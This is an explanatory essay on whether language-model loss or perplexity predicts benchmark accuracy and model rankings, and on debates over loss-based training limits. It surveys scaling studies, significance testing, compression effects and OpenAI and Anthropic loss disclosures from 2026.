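Two models that rank in opposite orders on loss and accuracy show that reversals can happen, but not how common they are. Comparisons of dozens or hundreds of models give a better idea. Among base models that differ widely in size, loss predicts accuracy well when accuracy is averaged over many tests. It does much worse on a single test or question, or when some of the models are instruction-tuned. It is least reliable for two models of nearly equal quality, which is the choice people most often face.

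### One question at a time

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) covers five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice tests. Models in a family differ in size and in how long they have trained. Pythia, for example, comes in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the researchers used eight saved copies of each. For every question, they measured how closely the models' scores followed their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which they estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

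They repeated the measurement at each step of the conversion from log-probability to a right or wrong answer. These are the results for ARC-Challenge:

| Score on the question | Questions whose score has a correlation above 0.75 with compute |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right answer | about 90% |
| Probability of the right answer | about 90% |
| Its share among the options | about 40% |
| Brier score | about 40% |
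| Right or wrong | fewer still |

Converting log-probabilities to probabilities preserves their order, so it doesn't change the rank correlations. The other tests showed the same pattern. The scores fell in this order in more than 80 percent of the combinations of test, model family and summary statistic.

The big drop comes when the score starts to include the wrong options. Extra compute makes the right answer more probable, but it usually makes the wrong options more probable too, by very uneven amounts. Among cases with the same probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude. The Brier score varies smoothly, but it shows the same drop because it also includes the wrong options.

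Part of the last drop, from share to right or wrong, occurs because answers are scored only as right or wrong. Suppose every model below some level of compute gets a question wrong and every model above it gets it right. If a fraction q of the models lies below that level, the correlation between compute rank and correctness is only √(3q(1 − q)). It can't exceed 0.87, and it passes 0.75 only when the switch falls in the middle half of the models. If all the models get the question right, the correlation is undefined. Accuracy on single questions would therefore look less predictable than the other scores even if the models improved steadily. This effect doesn't explain the fall from 90 to 40 percent, because the share among the options varies continuously.

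A close match with compute doesn't make the log-probability of the right answer a better measure of ability. If the wrong options also become more probable with compute, some of the steady rise reflects the model's growing familiarity with the kind of text the question uses. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why loss is easier to forecast than accuracy, but that doesn't settle which of the two a buyer or developer should care about.

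### Averages over many tests

The best-known evidence for close agreement is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The title refers to an old equivalence between prediction and compression. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, and the better the predictions, the fewer bits the compressed text needs. Huang and colleagues measure compression in bits per character, which for plain English is the same as bits per byte.

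The researchers collected about 100 million characters of each of three kinds of text: web pages, computer code (mainly Python) and mathematics papers. They used the newest material so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it, and gave every model the same maximum input of 1,900 tokens. They compared bits per character with scores on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics for 31 base models. Average score and average bits per character had a correlation of −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 points. Only the 19 general-purpose models took tests in all three areas (the others specialised in code or mathematics), so the overall figure is presumably based on those.

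Scores on single tests also correlated strongly with the loss in this study. The correlation was −0.95 for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, −0.89 for MMLU, and −0.88 for HellaSwag, where most models scored above 80 percent and so had little room to differ. Huang and colleagues scored MMLU by likelihood comparison without showing the options, to reduce the advantage of models trained on the multiple-choice format. This is sensible, but it also favours agreement with the loss, because both measures are computed from the same kind of probabilities.

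The agreement depends on which text is used to measure loss. It was much weaker between mathematics scores and loss on web pages, and between knowledge scores and loss on code. For MMLU, using textbooks instead of web pages strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. The amount of text mattered less, and the correlation for knowledge tests stopped improving at about 3 million characters.

Some models also consistently scored higher than their loss predicted. The Deepseek-coder models did so on two coding tests, and the researchers suspected that their training data had included material close to the tests. The three Qwen models did so in mathematics. They assigned such high probability to some test and practice questions that the questions were probably in their training data, so the researchers left these models out of the fit for mathematics. Leaving them out was reasonable, but the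 reported correlation therefore describes only models without known exposure to the tests, and someone comparing newly released models rarely knows which ones those are. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence? (2025)* also argues that a relationship found in ordinary text may not carry over to code, because code follows strict formal rules that ordinary language doesn't.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, controlled the training data instead. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. On average over 17 tests, the error rate followed the loss L along a smooth curve:

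error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from fitting the curve to a set of models, and the last part of the formula is perplexity to the power −γ. Such a curve can arise when a model must produce an exact answer. If the answer is five tokens long and the model's perplexity on such answers is 1.2, its chance of getting all five tokens right is roughly 1.2⁻⁵, or 0.40, so its error rate is about 60 percent. Lowering the perplexity to 1.1 would reduce the error rate to about 38 percent.

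The researchers used small models to fit one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to error. They then predicted the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose training took 20 times as much compute as all the fitted runs combined. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training text | Average of 17 tests | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
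|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.2% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.1% | 1.9% | 82.0% |

The average across tests was easy to predict, unlike results on individual tests. The smallest prediction errors were partly due to luck, though. When Gadre and colleagues dropped one 1.4-billion-parameter model from the fit for RedPajama, the error in predicting the average rose from 0.05 to 10.64 percent. They also kept only the 17 of 46 candidate tests on which a small model scored at least 10 points above chance, although they report that adding harder tests did not overturn the result.

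Averaging helps because misses on different tests partly cancel. If the misses on 17 tests were independent and equally large, averaging would cut the typical miss to about a quarter of its size. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that one source of error, the movement of probability between wrong options, doesn't cancel this way. Its effect on accuracy depends on whether either option was close to the right answer. The two findings are compatible if the wrong options have a similar effect on all models trained on the same text. The fitted constants would then absorb that effect, and the curve would fail for models trained on other text, where the effect differs.

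### Models from different developers

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a 2022 Stanford comparison of 30 models from 12 organisations, found that bits per byte on The Pile, a large public collection of text, was a poor predictor of accuracy across model families. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and two sizes of OPT consistently had the lowest bits per byte, but the most accurate model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which won more than 90 percent of its head-to-head comparisons with other models. Every model that clearly won more comparisons than it lost had at least 50 billion parameters, so GPT-J, with 6 billion, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, were not among the most accurate despite their low bits per byte.

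The Stanford researchers warn that some models, including GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, had trained on The Pile and others had not. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same five models also had the lowest bits per byte on two other collections, one of tweets and one of English from around the world. Instruction tuning is another likely cause. The first and third most accurate models had been tuned to follow instructions, which helps with test questions but does little to improve prediction of ordinary text. The comparison differs from that of Huang and colleagues in at least three ways: it mixed base and tuned models, used text that some models had trained on, and compared likelihood on one general collection of text with accuracy on many kinds of tests. Any of these could weaken the link between likelihood and accuracy, and the study did not vary them separately.

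Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, suspected that models rank differently on different tests largely because some have had more training relevant to a given test than others. To even this out, they fine-tuned each of 61 models separately on the training questions of each of 24 tests, which made 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then compared the scores. The models came from six families and had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The researchers also measured bits per byte on Wikipedia, StackExchange and scientific papers, using only text from 2025, which is later than any of the models.

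They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau) ÷ 2.

| Rankings compared | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
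|---|---|---|
| One test and another | 0.52 (76% of pairs agree) | 0.76 (88%) |
| Loss on one kind of text and one test | 0.48 (74%) | 0.74 (87%) |
| Average loss and average test score | 0.55 (78%) | 0.84 (92%) |

The first two rows matter most for the dispute over loss. Before fine-tuning, the ranking of models by loss differed from the ranking by a typical test, but the rankings by two typical tests differed almost as much from each other. Much of the apparent failure of loss therefore reflects a general problem, which is that any single score is a poor substitute for another. After fine-tuning, the ranking by loss agreed with the test rankings about as well as those rankings agreed with each other.

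The fine-tuned loss figures come from models that had been trained on the same kind of text, so the researchers also checked whether loss before fine-tuning predicted test results after it. It did for base models, with an average tau of 0.78, but the average was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning tends to raise test scores while making models worse at predicting general text, so an instruction-tuned model's loss understates what it can do.

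The result supports the view that a base model's loss measures how good the model can become at many tasks after some fine-tuning. For someone who will use a model as it is, the left-hand column is the relevant one, and there loss and a single test rank about a quarter of the pairs in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six tests on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, and the rankings may have agreed less on those tests. Many newer tests come without training questions, and some commercial developers do not make fine-tuning easy, so the method can't settle most comparisons of current commercial models.

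### Pilot runs for choosing training data

Developers often use scores to predict the result of a training run they haven't done yet. To choose between two collections of training text, they train a small model on each, then train the large model on the collection whose small model scored better. The best score for these pilot runs is the one that most often predicts which collection will produce the better large model, even if the developer ultimately cares about a different score.

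*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models can predict which training data will work better for large ones. The researchers trained 1,050 models, covering every combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They then compared the collections in all 300 possible pairs and counted how often the small models correctly predicted which collection would give higher accuracy at the largest size. That accuracy was measured on ten multiple-choice tests and averaged over the three seeds. Guessing would be right for 50 percent of pairs. Ranking the collections by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models was right for about 80 percent, using roughly 2 percent of the compute of a full-size run.

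They then replaced accuracy in the small models with other scores, all computed from the test questions and their options:

- the average probability of the right answer
- the average total probability of all the options, right and wrong
- the average share of the right answer among the options
- the average lead of the right answer over the strongest wrong one, in probability (the margin without the logarithm)

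At small sizes, the first two scores, which don't penalise a model for giving probability to wrong options, did at least as well as accuracy on most tests and clearly better on five of the ten. On those five, they identified the winners about equally well at every size, while accuracy, share and lead caught up only as the pilot run approached full size. Once the pilot run was within a factor of ten of full compute, accuracy tended to overtake the likelihood scores, which sometimes got worse.

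A score that rewards probability on wrong answers can still help to find the best training text, and Magnusson and colleagues suggest this is because the total probability shows whether a model's training covered the subject at all. Text with a lot of science makes both right and wrong answers to science questions more probable, and a larger model trained on it can learn to tell them apart. A small model with accuracy near chance can't yet do this, so its accuracy is mostly noise. A pilot model near full size resembles the final one, so its accuracy measures the target directly.

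The advantage was largest for two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, which are too hard for such small models. Ranking by accuracy was almost uninformative on these tests, while ranking by the probability of a correct program picked the right winner about 80 percent of the time. Ranking by probability did not help on two mathematics tests. The probability of the right answer in small models predicted its probability in large ones more than 80 percent of the time, but it did not predict accuracy. A likelihood score can thus rank training texts very consistently across model sizes and still rank them differently from accuracy.

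These results concern average probabilities on test answers, which are closely related to the loss on general text but not the same. The target was accuracy measured by comparing likelihoods in models with 1 billion parameters, which are tiny by present standards. The experiment is good evidence for using likelihood scores in very small pilot runs, but weaker evidence about pilot runs for models thousands of times larger, which can already answer many of the questions.

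*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures how useful a test is for comparing models by its ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the average score, and the noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few saved copies, also divided by the average. Suppose models trained on different texts score from 30 to 36 percent on one test, and a single model's score has a standard deviation of 0.6 points near the end of training. The ratio is then about 10. If the models score from 50 to 51.5 percent on another test, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the ratio is about 3, and the ranking is much more likely to change from one saved copy to the next.

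Using the same 25 collections of text, the researchers found that neither signal nor noise alone predicted how often a test picked the eventual winner, but the ratio of signal to noise did, with a correlation of 0.79 across tests. They report that tests became more reliable for these decisions when perplexity replaced accuracy or when results were averaged over several saved copies of a model. Dropping the noisiest parts of a test also helped, even when fewer than half the questions remained. A high ratio shows that a test separates models consistently, but not necessarily by the ability the developer wants to measure. The mathematics tests in *DataDecide* are a reason not to treat the two as the same.

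### Is the gap larger than the noise?

Before calling a difference between loss and accuracy a ranking disagreement, one should check that both differences are real. Accuracy on a test is an estimate from a sample of questions, and another sample would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

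Suppose model I gets 75 percent of 1,000 questions right and model J gets 77 percent. The standard errors are 1.37 and 1.33 points. If the models answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.37² + 1.33²), or 1.91 points. The 2-point gap is then about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30 percent of the time.

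But both models answered the same questions, and similar models tend to get the same ones right. Questions that both get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to the gap. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the questions on which the models differ. If J alone is right on b questions and I alone on c, then

paired statistic = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

If the models differ on 100 questions, and J wins 60 of them and I wins 40, the gap is still 20 questions, or 2 points, but the statistic is 20 ÷ 10 = 2.0. Conventionally, a value of about 2 is where researchers start to treat a difference as more than chance. The same 2-point gap can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the models differ:

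| Questions on which the models differ | J wins | I wins | Paired statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 364 | 192 | 172 | 1.05 |
| 200 | 110 | 90 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 2.83 |

The first row matches the calculation for separate samples because two models with these accuracies would differ on about 365 questions if their mistakes were independent. The evidence in the third row is still borderline, since by an exact calculation a fair coin has a 5.7 percent chance of splitting 100 tosses at least as unevenly as 60 to 40. If the models differ on a tenth of all questions and the true gap is 2 points, a test needs about 1,950 questions to have an 80 percent chance of reaching a statistic of 2. These calculations require each model's result on each question, which published accuracies don't provide.

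Pairing matters for loss too, and usually more than for accuracy. Documents differ greatly in how predictable they are, and tokens within a document are not independent, so the document is the natural unit of comparison. Suppose that, over 200 documents, each model's average loss per document has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and model I's loss is 0.02 nats lower than model J's on average. If we treat the two sets of losses as separate samples, the standard error of the gap is 0.05, more than twice the gap itself. But if the difference between the models' losses has a standard deviation of only 0.1 across documents, the paired standard error is 0.007, and the gap is nearly three standard errors. A small loss advantage is therefore often well established when an accuracy gap in the opposite direction is not. In the example, I has the lower loss and J the higher accuracy, but with 200 differing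 questions the reversal could easily be due to chance.

Comparing two models on many tests also makes chance differences more likely. If the models are equally good, there is about a 37 percent chance that at least one of ten independent tests will show a paired statistic beyond 2 in either direction. A reversal on one test out of ten therefore needs stronger evidence than a reversal on a test chosen in advance.

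Sampling error covers only the choice of questions, so a developer who wants to know whether one training text is better than another also has to allow for variation in training. Magnusson and colleagues retrained the same models from different random starts and found that accuracy varied between repeats with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tests. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points, so a 2-point gap may be weak evidence that one text is better, even if a paired test shows that the two finished models differ. Accuracy also varies within a run, and Heineman and colleagues found that ARC-Challenge scores covered a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 saved copies of models with 1 billion parameters. They trained 20 more models and found that, across tests, this variation closely tracked the variation between random starts and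 between orderings of the training data, which takes more compute to measure. A developer can therefore get a rough idea of training noise from a single run.

### Choosing between two close models

Loss can correlate strongly with score across many models and still often misrank close pairs. Huang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how often the model with the lower loss has the lower score. Their line predicts a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 points. If two models' errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between those errors has a standard deviation of 3.1 × √2, or 4.4 points.

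| Gap in score that loss predicts | Chance that the ranking is reversed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 41% |
| 2 points | 32% |
| 5 points | 13% |
| 10 points | 1% |

When loss predicts a gap of 1 point between two models, it picks the better one little more often than a coin flip would. The correlation of −0.93 is so strong because the models covered a wide range, with scores that must have had a standard deviation of about 8 points. Among models whose predicted scores had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same typical prediction error would weaken the correlation to about −0.54, even though the relationship between loss and accuracy would be the same.

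The errors are also partly systematic. Deepseek-coder models of every size score above the line on coding tests, so in a comparison with another family their errors would all be in the same direction, and testing on more questions would not remove them. Such errors may largely cancel within one family or among models trained on the same text, which is one reason to trust loss more for choosing between sizes or training settings than between developers.

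More training compute tends to both lower loss and raise accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86 percent of the variation in scores across models and tests, and that it rose with training compute. A model with 70 million parameters and one with 14 billion differ mostly on that factor, so nearly any measure will rank them correctly. Two models considered for the same job usually have similar sizes and training compute. They differ in training text, tokenizer, exposure to test material or later tuning, and these can change loss without changing accuracy, or improve one while worsening the other.

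## Models changed after training, and developers' own loss records

Comparing a model with an altered copy of itself removes most of the differences that complicate comparisons between developers, since the two share their original training text and usually their tokenizer. Developers routinely extend the amount of text a model can read, shrink the model to run on cheaper hardware, and train it further to follow instructions and to reason. Any of these changes can affect task results considerably while barely changing the loss on ordinary text. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published loss figures for their own commercial models, which show how large the effect of further training has become.

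### Long texts

A model that can take in a whole book may still make little use of the early chapters. Loss is a poor test of this, because most tokens in a long text can be predicted from the few sentences just before them. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, argue that perplexity fails on long-text tasks because it averages over all tokens, including these easy ones. They propose scoring only the key tokens, which a model predicts much better with the distant text than without it.

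An evaluator model picks the key tokens. It computes each token's probability twice, once after the full text and once after a shortened text that keeps only the nearest part:

gain = ln p(token | full text) − ln p(token | nearby text only)

A token counts as key if the gain exceeds a threshold and the token is reasonably probable after the full text. The second condition leaves out tokens that stay improbable, such as a rare name whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million. The score for the model under test is its average loss on the key tokens alone.

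With invented numbers, suppose a text of 10,000 tokens has 50 key tokens.

| | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the 9,950 ordinary tokens, nats | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Loss on the 50 key tokens, nats | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Average loss over all tokens, nats | 1.806 | 1.813 |
| Typical probability of a key token | 0.05 | 0.61 |

Model K has the lower loss, but model L is the better choice for answering questions about the start of the text. Fang and colleagues report a correlation as strong as −0.96 between perplexity on key tokens and scores on long-text benchmarks, far stronger than the correlation for ordinary perplexity.

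The method is limited by its evaluator model. If the evaluator can't use a remark on page 2 to predict a word on page 90, the word never counts as key, and a better model gets no credit for predicting it. Averaging over easy tokens also can't fully explain why loss is misleading on long inputs. In the parity experiment by Veličković and colleagues, loss was misleading on long strings even though the model gave only one answer per string, so there were no easy tokens to dilute it. Overconfidence was the more likely cause. Scoring only key tokens doesn't correct overconfidence, and it still ignores wrong answers that a model might prefer.

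### Compression

Quantization stores a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in fewer bits. Pruning sets many of the weights to zero. Engineers have often defended such compression methods by showing that perplexity on a standard text hardly changes.

The 2026 compression experiments by Xu and by Abbas and colleagues, described earlier, give this practice little support. The link between perplexity and accuracy varied from test to test, and the measured change in accuracy depended on the scoring method. Older pruning results are similar. Khanal and Capone (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on Task-Specific Performance of Large Language Models*, applied two pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, to Llama 2 7B. Perplexity did not worsen much even with half the weights removed, but results on practical tasks fell significantly.

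Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, found that pruning only 25 to 30 percent of a model's weights could seriously hurt its performance on tasks that need a lot of knowledge, and that quantization did less harm. Yet models with at least half their weights removed were still good at finding and summarising information in the prompt. This suggests that pruning mainly damages the facts a model has stored, and its command of language much less.

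That kind of damage would barely change the loss on ordinary text. Suppose one token in 200 depends on a stored fact, and pruning adds 1 nat to the loss on each of these tokens and nothing to the rest. The average loss rises by 0.005 nats and perplexity by half a percent. But the probability of a right answer that was at 0.60 falls to 0.22, so a wrong option can easily become more likely.

Compression can also change many answers without changing either loss or accuracy much. Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need*, call these changes flips, in which some right answers become wrong and a similar number of wrong ones become right. For example, suppose compression adds a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, to the score of every token. If the original model is well calibrated, its expected loss rises by at most about 0.2² ÷ 2, or 0.02 nats. If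 the margins on a two-option test are normally distributed with a mean of 1 nat and a standard deviation of 2, about 4 percent of the answers flip, but accuracy falls only from 69.1 to 69.0 percent. Halving the errors cuts the rise in loss to a quarter but only halves the share of flipped answers.

Random errors therefore explain flips but not a large fall in accuracy, which requires damage concentrated on particular skills or facts. Dutta and colleagues recommend using the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the compressed model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and found that it correlates well with the share of flips. Khanal and Capone propose a related distance. Both measures include the probabilities of tokens that did not occur, which the loss leaves out.

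### Two companies' loss records

Post-training, the training that follows next-token prediction, changes a model more than long inputs or compression do. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. Developers used to keep loss figures for the strongest models private, so outsiders could not compare the gains from the two stages of training.

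Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published such figures on 22 November 2026 in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They are the losses of OpenAI's base models, before any post-training, on the company's internal computer code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has used this test since GPT-3.5 and keeps the code out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The typical token's probability therefore rose from 0.37 to 0.47 and then to 0.48.

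These changes look small, but OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems when their loss was about 0.76. Raschka notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that the chart measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well the loss still correlates with perceived performance in real use.

Pachocki proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. As 机器之心 summarises his reasons, one number covers a broad range of abilities and doesn't hit a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do. It may also provide early signs of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and developers can compute it before reinforcement learning begins. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of between 0.68 and 0.70,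 though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. He also published Anthropic's own loss figures, which fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

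The two companies measured loss on different text and in different units, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. The figures 0.237 and 0.761 therefore don't show that Claude Fable 5.2 predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan presented the loss figures alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes how the original index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. 机器之心 and Faisal report the loss figures and Anthropic's scores below from Kaplan's post. The last column comes from Epoch's public index, as given in its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

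| Model | Loss before post-training | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

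GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by 22 points on Anthropic's version of the index but have almost the same loss, probably because OpenAI built all three on the same base model or on close relatives. OpenAI measured the loss before reinforcement learning, so any two models that share a base have the same loss on this measure, whatever the developer does to them afterwards. These figures therefore don't show that reinforcement learning improved the models without lowering their loss.

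GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 nats lower than o3's, which is more than OpenAI's models gained in an average year before 2026, yet it scores 12 points lower. The difference in score is unlikely to be noise, because Epoch AI's ranges for the two models don't overlap (131.4 to 139.3 for GPT-4.5 and 143.9 to 148.9 for o3). A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

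Both measurements can be right. GPT-4.5 was a larger model, but OpenAI released it without the long-reasoning training that o1 and o3 had received. Its lower loss suggests it was a better base for further training, even though the index shows that o3 was the better finished model. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment supports this reading, since base-model loss predicted scores much better once every model had received comparable further training. Faisal quotes Kaplan making a similar point, that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

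Kaplan picked these models to show a disagreement, so they don't reveal how often one occurs. Anthropic's 2026 models give a different impression:

| Anthropic model | Loss | Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
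| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The seven models make 21 pairs, and the model with the lower loss has the higher score in 20 of them. The exception is the unreleased August model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower. All seven come from one company within about six months and presumably went through similar post-training, so one would expect loss to rank them well. It does, even though their losses are close together.

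### What the index measures

The Epoch index and Anthropic's version of it combine many benchmarks, most of which do not ask a model to choose between paired options. A disagreement between loss and the index shows that loss before post-training is an incomplete guide to what a finished model can do, but it doesn't show how the same models would rank on minimal pairs.

The index has an arbitrary scale, which Epoch fixed by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how the group built a companion index for mathematics on the same scale. It gives every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which says how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability that a model answers the question correctly is then

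p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Fitting these numbers to the results lets researchers compare models that took different tests. A model gets a high ability estimate by answering hard questions correctly, and the fit doesn't use the probabilities the model gave to its answers. An index of this kind is therefore an accuracy measure, smoothed over many tests.

Part of the gap between loss and the index may come from which skills the benchmarks test. In three of the four measures that Epoch AI studied, progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. These measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has the most effect because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model five attempts and no tools. It showed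 no speed-up, although Epoch had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. If the other three measures overstate how general the gains are, the improvement that loss fails to capture is somewhat smaller than the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 suggest.

机器之心 reports that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. This doesn't affect comparisons between models from the same company, but it makes GPT-6.2 Astra's 176.4 points hard to compare with Fable 5.2's 179.4.

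### A change of pace in 2026

Loss and capability did not move together in OpenAI's record. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are nearly three years apart. On Epoch's public index, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

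In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR puts the speed-up at between 4 and 10 times and that the capabilities index did not speed up by a similar amount.

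A gap in loss therefore doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress. The 0.026 nats between GPT-4.5 and o3 correspond to about 14 months of improvement at the old pace and two months at the new one. Capability sped up at a different time. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for most of that period.

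Several people have questioned whether the bend in OpenAI's curve is real or what it means. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI moved to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and that the figures may not correct for it. Loss per token rises when a tokenizer splits the same text into fewer tokens. At a loss of 0.90, using 2.5 percent fewer tokens raises the loss by 0.023, about as much as a year of progress at the old pace lowered it. A change of that size could hide real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the curve look too flat there. It could not produce the steep fall of 2026, which is several times larger.

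The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out code is small. A small sample matters less here than it would for accuracy, as in other paired comparisons of loss, but one company's code can still favour models that happened to train on more code of that kind.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, accepts the bend but not the suggestion that research itself has sped up. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model of about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. On this account, the two lines reflect when OpenAI trained its base models as much as how fast anyone was learning to train them. gw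 treats this as the leading explanation but does not claim to have proved it. Plotting loss against training compute instead of date, as Raschka would like, would help separate the timing of training from the pace of research, but the published chart gives only dates.

### Open models at a fixed loss

Figures from two companies, selected and published by those companies, can't show how much loss usually leaves out. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a more systematic estimate. In a study posted on 30 November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models whose base models are also public. They have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted the equation

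index score = c₀ + c₁ × (loss of the base model) + c₂ × (release date of the finished model)

The two inputs together accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores on Epoch's index. The coefficient on the date was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. So for two models with equally good base models, released 18 months apart, the equation predicts that the later one will score about 10 points higher.

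The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Ivanov divides the yearly gain at a fixed loss, 6.9 points, by that figure and concludes that models at a fixed loss improve about 52 percent as fast as the best open models, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at best halve their pace of progress.

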